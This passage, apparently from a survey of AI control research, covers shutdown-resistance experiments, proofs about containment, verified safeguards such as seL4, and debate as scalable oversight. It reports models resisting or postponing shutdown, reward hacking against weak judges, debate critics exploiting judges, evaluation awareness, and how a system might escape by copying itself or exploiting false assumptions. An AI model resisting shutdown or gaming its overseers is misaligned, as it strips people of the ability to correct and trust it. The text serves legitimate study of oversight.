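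Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that the models should comply even if shutdown interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

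Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a stricter measure, which counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first. Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs under the original instructions and in 84% when warned in advance that it must allow a shutdown. It complied every time in three other tests: when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and how to comply, when it was told that a newer model would replace it, and when the shutdown came only after it had finished the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of these three tests.

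The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive did. A commenter on their post replied that no survival drive was needed to explain it. He thought the models had noticed, as people worried about shutdown have always predicted, that shutdown would stop them from finishing the task. He thought explicit instructions had outweighed this reasoning, but he doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut of this kind. One of the researchers answered that the models had reasoned only about the task in front of them, which was not evidence of a general tendency to preserve themselves.

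The results partly support both sides. Google DeepMind found resistance while a task was unfinished and none once it was done, as Russell's argument predicts. But the results also show that, unlike the coffee robot, these models respond strongly to what people tell them and do not pursue the maths task above everything else.

Thorstad also urges caution because Schlatter and his colleagues studied only one task, in which continuing to work did no significant harm, and because most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model.

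*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much broader experiment, inserted shutdown requests into records of software work and tested how seven models responded. The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten points in each record, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models. Models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. The researchers counted postponing, refusing or continuing the task as non-compliance. The overall rate of non-compliance was 0.8% in one collection of coding tasks, 3.6% in the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

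They also ran tests without the signature check, and others in which they hid a fake shutdown request in a file or search result that the model read while working. When the request was fake, the model was wrong to stop. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Non-compliance with a signature check | Non-compliance without one | Stopped for a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
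| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Ignoring an unsigned message can be sensible, since a model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests and almost all the fake ones, but obeyed every request it could check. Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the non-compliance, because 61% of the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task took priority or was nearly finished. Biyani and colleagues caution that these stated reasons do not establish what caused the behaviour.

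The results don't suggest that more capable models are always harder to stop. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5, among the most capable of the seven, had rates of 0.3% or less in all three collections when they could check the signature. But a model that refused these requests hadn't defeated an off switch, because an operator could still have ended the program. The tests also began only when the request arrived, so they couldn't measure whether a model would persuade its operator never to make one.

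Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes low rates of resistance harder to interpret. Gemini sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each record from their study was to come from a test. The average estimate was above 90% for both collections of set tasks and 79% for the developer sessions, close to the 81% for records of real use. The developer sessions are therefore the more convincing evidence, although all the goals in them came from the instructions. A misaligned system might resist shutdown to pursue goals it acquired in training, and tests of this kind might not reveal those goals.

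### The five questions

1. **Who designed whom?** People design both the machine and its switch, so they can try to give the machine aims under which it leaves the switch alone. Carey's misplaced plus sign shows how little it takes to get those aims wrong.
2. **Does the stronger party want to escape the limit?** The coffee robot does until it has delivered the coffee. The robot in the off-switch game doesn't, as long as it is unsure enough and the human's judgement is good enough.
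3. **Can the weaker party check results more cheaply than it could produce them?** Pressing a switch costs almost nothing, but knowing when to press it may take as much understanding as the work itself. The toddler in the car could press the button and would have no idea when to.
4. **Can the weaker party survive a failure and correct it?** In the experiments, the researchers could simply start again. If a system had already copied itself to computers its overseers don't control, their switch would turn off only the original.
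5. **How large is the gap?** The models in these experiments do not far exceed their overseers at the tasks that matter for control. The theory suggests that a system's reason to defer shrinks as the gap grows, unless the system remains uncertain about something that people can still judge better than it can.

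## Proofs that containment is impossible, and provable safeguards

Carey wanted an off switch to rest on one small, verified component, meaning one that has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. Such a proof covers every case, so it might still hold for a system far more capable than the models in the shutdown experiments. Some researchers think proofs of this kind are the only reliable way to control such a system. Others say that containing it is mathematically impossible. The theorems on the two sides are compatible, because the impossibility results concern checking every possible program, while the proposed safeguards only require checking the programs people decide to run.

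### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program could check each even number from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. Anyone who could always predict whether a program stops could therefore settle the conjecture without doing any number theory.

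In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can predict whether a program will stop. Suppose a checker could take any program and any input and always answer correctly, "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could use it to write another program, called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that is always correct cannot exist.

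In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from whether a program stops to how it behaves in general. No program can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about what any given program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. For example, nobody can write a program that always determines whether another program will ever print the letter X. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than 1,000 lines, because a program can count the lines.

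### A program that defeats any harm checker

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They imagine an overseer who checks, before a machine acts, whether its action would harm people. They call the check Harm(*R*, *D*), where *R* is the machine's program and *D* is its input, the state of the world. The overseer blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run otherwise. The proof that no such check can work for all programs has five steps.

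1. Suppose that Harm always gives the correct answer in a finite time.
2. Write a program, HaltHarm, that takes any program *T* and input *I*, runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful instruction.
4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* stops, for every *T* and *I*.
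5. Turing proved that nothing can reveal this, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is valid, and it shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input will cause harm. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that the core of the argument goes back to Rice.

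The proof does not depend on intelligence. HaltHarm can be very simple, and the checker could be far more capable than the program it checks. The same theorem applies to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but the theorem is not evidence either way.

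Alfonseca and colleagues connect the theorem to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that the state of the world it receives as input may contain any program. CSER replies that a machine able to run any program need not run every program it meets. A person with paper and pencil can in principle carry out any program too, but people choose their calculations for a reason, and engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary code. Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions because they think a machine must be fully general to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, but they do not prove this. The Max Planck Society nonetheless presented the result to the public under the title *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes well beyond the theorem.

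### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular system. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes, which anyone can see is harmless. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Some individual programs do behave in ways that no checker can predict for every input. HaltHarm is one, because it runs whatever program it receives and then does harm, but nobody has to build an AI that way.

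Alfonseca and colleagues use the "busy beaver" problem to show how hard checking is, but people have solved particular cases of it. Among programs of a given size for a very simple computer, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on its tape before it stops. No general method can find it for every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, nobody had settled the question for size five, because about 40 programs had neither stopped nor been proved to run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every remaining case and had a computer check the proof. Such progress may not continue for long, because the best program of size six known in 2021 already ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

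The theorem also allows for a checker that never accepts a harmful program, as long as it rejects some harmless ones. Programmers use such checkers every day. A type checker, for example, makes sure that a program never treats one kind of data as another, such as by multiplying a word. Suppose a programmer declares that "price" holds a number, then adds an instruction to replace it with the word "free" if the square of some whole number is negative. No whole number has a negative square, so the instruction would never run and the program would work correctly. The type checker rejects the program anyway, because it doesn't check whether the instruction can ever run. But it always finishes, and in a well-designed language no program it accepts will ever make this kind of mistake.

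A harm checker could handle HaltHarm the same way, by rejecting every program that contains the harmful instruction. Its only error would be to block a harmless program whenever *T* runs forever.

| Checker | Harmful programs it accepts | Harmless programs it rejects | Possible for all programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | None | None | No |
| Rejects whatever it can't certify | None | Some | Yes |
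| Runs the program in isolation for an hour and accepts it if nothing bad happens | Some | None | Yes |
| Rejects everything | None | All | Yes, but useless |

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could make the error rate arbitrarily small, though not zero. For safety, it matters more whether the remaining errors are approvals of harmful programs or rejections of safe ones. Real programs don't contain an instruction labelled "harm humans", so a checker that rejected every program whose effects on people it couldn't certify might reject everything worth running. Whether it would is an engineering question that computability theory doesn't answer.

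### Restricting AI to systems that people can check

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts the theorem and proposes building only AI systems that are certain to stop. A basic neural network is certain to stop because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If the inputs have a fixed length, an overseer could in principle check the output for every possible input. This is infeasible in practice, because an input of 300 bits, or about 37 typed characters, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

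Melo and colleagues also describe a less demanding method, in which a second program judges each output and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable stock answer. The combined system provably never produces an output that the judge rejects. The proof requires the AI to stop, which an agent that calls a model repeatedly may not do, so they add a limit on the number of steps. They note that being able to decide whether a system is safe doesn't make it safe, and that the main difficulty is writing the judge. When the capability gap is large, writing the judge is most of the control problem, because a judge that can't detect what is wrong with a plan will approve it, and the proof will still be valid.

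In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that checking a finite system at one moment isn't enough if the system rewrites itself. He argues that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. Having another AI supervise the system raises the same question about the supervisor. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep a safety certificate permanently.

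This result, too, concerns a checker that is always right. Engineers could instead make the system accept a change only when a fixed, trusted checker certifies the new version. Safety would then carry over from each version to the next, although the system would have to reject many improvements, including some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita regards such safeguards as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness, which seems fair, but his theorem doesn't show how large the sacrifice has to be.

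### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy draws a much broader conclusion from such results. In *On Controllability of AI*, he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of "impossible", one for a mathematical proof from stated axioms and one for "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he aims for the first and will give proofs where he can.

The formal part of his case consists of undecidability results and a short paradox about orders. A machine that must carry out every order literally can't deal with the order "Disobey!", because obeying it means disobeying it. This proves that no machine can obey every possible order. But a soldier couldn't obey that order either, and his officers wouldn't lose control of him as a result.

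The rest of the case is informal. Yampolskiy asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence, and examines only what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons, plausibly, that anyone who could control this system could also control easier ones. But the easier ones might be controllable even if this one isn't. He grants that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, and he leaves the cases in between for future work. He treats the worst case as decisive because he expects advances in technology to make it unavoidable eventually, but people could still decide not to build such a system.

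He also argues that when human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Taken literally, this treats a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction like a one-in-ten risk. His position is stronger if the annual risk stays constant, because it adds up over time. But the risk might fall as people learn. If it were 1% in the first year and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. Nobody has proved that overseers could or couldn't achieve such a decline.

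### No intelligence can defeat a valid proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) also start from mathematics but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do something provably impossible. An AI might persuade a human guard to open a door, but it can't make a correct proof checker accept an invalid proof.

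Their plan depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding one can mean searching through an enormous number of possibilities, whereas checking it only means confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker for one formal language, Metamath, that consists of about 300 lines of code. A person could read all 300 lines and then rely on the checker, even for a proof that an AI wrote and no human could follow. (Interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a stronger prover, take this idea further.)

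The main tool Tegmark and Omohundro propose is proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it obeys the recipient's rules. The recipient's computer checks the proof and doesn't run the program if the proof is missing or wrong. The undecidability theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, because the checker rejects any program it can't certify. The AI may write the program and the proof, but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips, drones and DNA-making machines to enforce such rules in their hardware.

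They expect neural networks to be too messy to verify, so an AI would have to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code. They acknowledge that one way to do this might need an AI as capable as a person, and by then it could be too late. In 2023 they wrote that no AI could yet verify code automatically at the necessary scale, though they hoped one soon would.

### The three parts of a guarantee

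The following year, a larger group that included both of them set out a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). In this framework, a safety guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | What it does | A weak version | A strong version |
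|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification | States formally which effects are acceptable | The intuitions of human judges | Comprehensive rules, written by hand in a formal language |
| Verifier | Shows how far the system meets the specification, according to the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

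The guarantee can set a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. One proposed example is a DNA-making machine that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the world model could describe how the machine turns instructions into molecules. The verifier would then prove that no instruction leads to a sequence on the list.

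Even if this proof were perfect, someone could order two permitted fragments and join them in another laboratory, which is outside the world model, or design a new pathogen that isn't on the specification's list. Neither would make the proof invalid, because it covers only the machine as the designers described it and the dangers they wrote down.

### How well the model fits the world

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough, and reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe according to the model, and the chance that the model is wrong at any step is at most *ε*. Then the system is safe for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*. If *ε* is one in a thousand, this is about 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and less than 1% for 5,000. A long-running system therefore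 needs an extremely accurate model. The limit on *ε* also has to hold for the actions the system actually chooses. As with LeCun's guardrails, a capable planner may favour actions whose harm the model has missed.

They also argue that if an AI can be a serious danger, accurate models of the world must be possible, because the AI would need one to carry out complicated plans reliably. But an AI could have such a model without its overseers being able to obtain or understand it. A proof of safety also has to cover every route to harm, while the AI needs to understand only one.

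The best reply from proponents of provable safeguards is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. An overseer can then inspect the assumptions and monitor whether they still hold. Some could fail in ways no one expects. Ben Goertzel, whom Yampolskiy quotes, has noted that a proof of safety might no longer apply if physicists revised the laws of physics.

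People are especially hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving safety for a whole range of things a person might do, rather than predicting what anyone will do. But if the range includes a person who believes whatever the AI says and acts on it, the verifier may be unable to certify any AI that talks to people. If the range excludes that person, the proof provides no protection against persuasion.

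*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but notes that formal world models "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose errors people can measure and whose predictions a verifier can analyse. It cites early results for parts of this proposal but presents the whole as a vision.

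### A verified system and its limits

The best-known verified system is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the revised plan for a British research programme, reports that verified components such as seL4 on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by a team of testers.

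If its assumptions hold, seL4 prevents a program in one compartment, however intelligent, from using the kernel to reach memory it has no permission to use. Few other safety mechanisms are so nearly unaffected by the capability gap.

The seL4 proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware works as described. But repeatedly reading the same rows of some memory chips can change data in neighbouring rows, so a program can alter memory without being granted access by the kernel. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses of this kind. The specification also doesn't cover what a program does with the access it has been given, so if people let an AI use a helicopter's controls, seL4 won't stop it from crashing the helicopter.

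Size is another limit. The original proof needed more than 20 lines for each line of code, and Ammann says the effort has historically scaled poorly as systems grow. She hopes AI will change this, since it already writes software much faster than people can verify it, but she says how much it can help depends on how reliable and aligned it is. As AI takes over more of the proving, she expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit.

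The British programme's history suggests that the more ambitious version is still far off. Its original plan in 2024 was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme had moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building verification tools, and would begin with cybersecurity. This work would make software harder for an AI to attack, which is useful against a misaligned system but a much smaller aim than certifying the AI itself.

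Verification of AI agents is less advanced still. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translating English instructions into formal specifications usually gets the grammar right but often gets the meaning wrong, so a proof may give false assurance. Monitoring an agent while it works is the only method already in production use, and its guarantees cover one or a few steps. In one study, blocking most individually unsafe actions didn't reliably make the agent complete its task safely.

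### The five questions

1. **Who designed whom?** People design the AI, the checker and the rules. This method depends on that more than any other, because a proof is far easier to obtain for a system that engineers built to have one.
2. **Does the stronger party want to escape the limit?** A valid proof holds for a hostile system as well as a friendly one. A hostile system does have more reason to look for something that the world model left out.
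3. **Can the weaker party check results more cheaply than it could produce them?** Yes, when the result is a formal proof, and the difference can be enormous. There is no comparable shortcut for checking that a specification says what people meant.
4. **Can the weaker party survive a failure and correct it?** Engineers can replace a faulty memory chip or add a missing rule. They may not get the chance if they first learn of a false assumption when an AI uses it to escape.
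5. **How large is the gap?** A valid proof holds whatever the size of the gap. The assumptions behind it become less safe as the gap grows, because a more capable system is more likely to find one that is false.

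## Weak checkers and strong provers

A proof checker reads a finished proof and accepts or rejects it. An overseer who can also ask questions is in a stronger position, and can sometimes get the truth out of a far more capable system, even one trying to deceive her. Computer scientists have studied this situation since the 1980s. They call the untrusted party the prover and the weaker one the verifier, and often assume that the prover has unlimited computing power. AI researchers are trying to extend the results to questions that only human judgement can settle, which is harder.

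### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

Finding the factors of a number, like finding a formal proof, can take far more work than checking the result. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could try the prime numbers in order and would succeed with the 23rd, which is 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. For a well-chosen number of 600 digits, no known method would let today's computers find the factors in a reasonable time, but a laptop could check them almost instantly.

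This works when a short piece of evidence settles the claim. A prover can show that some software has a security hole by demonstrating an attack, but may have no short evidence that the software has no holes. An overseer will often want to check negative claims like this. Interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the prover, can settle some of them.

### Which graph was it?

A graph here is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are the same by giving the new names. It is less obvious how to show that they are different, because the dots of a 20-dot graph can be renamed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to try to match the other.

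Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a method in the 1980s.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles the names of its dots at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.
4. They repeat this 20 times, with a new toss and a new shuffle each time. She accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

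Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot. An honest prover can still tell them apart after any shuffle, because only the hexagon is in one piece. But if both graphs were hexagons, a shuffled copy of one would look exactly like a shuffled copy of the other. A prover that falsely claimed they were different would have to guess, and would be right half the time. Its chance of passing all 20 rounds would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

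Greater intelligence doesn't help a lying prover, because the shuffled graph doesn't contain the information it needs. The verifier doesn't have to know how to tell the graphs apart, but she does have to keep her coin tosses secret. A prover that could read her notes or predict her random numbers would pass every time, so the method relies on a small amount of containment.

### What a single prover can prove

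In the early 1990s, Adi Shamir proved that this kind of questioning lets a verifier with a modest amount of time check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving it would take astronomically long. ("Modest" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) One such problem is whether a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. The theorem, called IP = PSPACE, also shows that a single prover can't convince such a verifier of the answers to any harder class of problems.

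The theorem applies only to problems with a precise mathematical definition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts. Whether a clause is acceptable depends on human judgement, which researchers have to treat as a black box because they can query it but can't write out how it works. IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box.

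A single prover can still handle some of these cases. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a method for questions whose answer would stay the same if a small fraction of the human judgements were wrong. The verifier can spot-check a few judgements instead of repeating them all. If the answer depends on every judgement being right, she may have to check every one. Other researchers have proved that no single-prover method works for all such questions.

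### Adding an opponent

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed adding a second prover. Two equally capable AI systems take turns defending opposing answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers train both systems to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Debate is a leading method of scalable oversight, the attempt to let a weaker overseer reliably judge or train a stronger system.

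*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value. The code's author traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to a step that uses a library (ready-made code). The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

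The argument from complexity theory generalises this example. Suppose a debater defends a conclusion that rests on a million small steps. The debater states what should be true halfway through, and its opponent says which half contains an error. They keep dividing the disputed part in the same way, and after 20 divisions only one step is left for the judge to check. Irving and his colleagues proved that, if both sides play perfectly, such a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result holds when the steps involve human judgement.

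But the opponent has to know which half contains the error. Irving and his colleagues assumed that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Chen and colleagues point out that this may or may not be true in a particular setting.

### Lies that nobody can locate

In 2020, Beth Barnes described an important exception that researchers call the obfuscated-arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors, but neither knows what they are. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't say which without finding a factor, so he has to guess and will probably lose.

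In this case the judge could run the quick test herself. Most questions have no such test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments arose without prompting in Barnes's practice debates.

Doubly-efficient debate, the method in the 2023 paper, avoids the problem by making the debater write out the whole argument instead of dividing it up. The opponent then points to a faulty step, and the judge checks it. An honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. A human rater would read only a small, fixed number of sentences from a contract, however long it was. The method works only where the debater can produce the full argument and people could verify it given enough time. For software, this could mean documenting why every line is correct.

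In prover-estimator debate, the prover still divides its claim into smaller ones, but the opponent, called the estimator, now assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and its reward is proportional to the estimator's error. If one of ten claims is false and neither side can identify it, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which 90% is off by only 10 percentage points. If it obfuscates again at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point, so hiding the flaw earns the prover very little.

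The prover can also lose with a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities would overturn the conclusion. Like a type checker, the method errs on the side of rejection. It also needs each division to produce only a few claims, because in the proof each extra claim per division multiplies the computation that the estimator may need by about eight. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the authors later found and corrected.

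Those three and one other have since published a simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The opponent can win by showing that an argument is too fragile, and otherwise chooses a smaller claim to dispute at random, with suitable odds. Suppose a debater says that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and the judge will accept the assumption if a majority do. If a majority do not, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. A random pick from the 66 then has about a one in four chance of finding one of them. If the debater had claimed only 50 supporting papers, one false claim could decide the matter, and a random pick might have only a one in 50 chance of finding it.

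The odds get worse when each claim rests on further claims. With five levels like the first example, the chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is about one in 1,000. The opponent would need roughly 4,700 tries to be 99% sure of reaching one, far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better while treating human judgement as a black box. In their method, each side also does best by being honest on every question, whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over many questions.

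All these guarantees assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Real judges sometimes don't, and a capable debater may learn when.

### Experiments with real judges

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues published one of the most encouraging results. Two language models debated questions about a story that the judge couldn't read, and software verified the passages they quoted. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, against 60% without a debate. When weaker language models judged, debate raised their accuracy from 48% to 76%. Earlier studies had found less benefit when the judge could read the whole text, which suggests that some of the improvement came from seeing parts of the story.

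Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models to judge stronger ones on subjects including mathematics, coding and logic. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, and debate generally did better. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

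*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. The study tested five pairs of models on programming problems or visual puzzles. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. Debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 percentage points for three pairs, on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, and made no significant difference for the other two.

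Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. In those cases, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because a critic with no more knowledge than the judge has little to offer.

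### Human judges with false beliefs

A judge may also start with a false belief that a debater can exploit. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges with strong views on claims about COVID-19. After a debate, people judged 70.1% of the claims correctly. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5% correctly.

A newer experiment had nearly the opposite result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five versions of a test on unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". About half began with a false belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

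In the basic version of debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The improvement is real but modest. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right at the end, which is not clearly better than the 50% expected from chance. Consultancy made no significant difference (accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%). Combining several judges' votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

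AI judges had mixed results. When not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also gave groups of AI judges conflicting beliefs and had them discuss the debates. In groups of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In groups of three, they gave up 25.8% of right answers and 17.7% of wrong ones. In groups of different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of groups of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the arithmetic of layered defences, in which a second check adds little if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

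### Training a model to win

In those experiments the debaters weren't learning from the judges. In training, a model gets thousands of chances to learn what a judge will accept, so any systematic weakness in the judge matters more.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a problem known as reward hacking. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and didn't decline afterwards. Training with the correct answers gave 77.3%, but overseers of a more capable system often wouldn't have those answers.

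The critic became a problem too. In early runs it won almost every time by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. Limiting it to 150 words or fewer fixed this, but may have prevented it from explaining real errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and others, in which solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

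Debate can make a weak judge more useful during training, at least in a subject where researchers can look up the right answers. Without those answers, they might not have noticed that their critic was winning by being long-winded.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Debate is meant to work even when the judge can be persuaded of falsehoods, as long as someone argues for the truth. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which nobody argued the other side. AI systems and people tried to persuade a total of 6,923 participants in written conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader. The table gives the average change compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

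| Persuader | Preparation | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 earlier conversations for a typical canvasser | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion contest | Three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | Eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 points |
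| AI held to human speed and length | None | About 10 points |
| AI without these limits | None | About 13 points |

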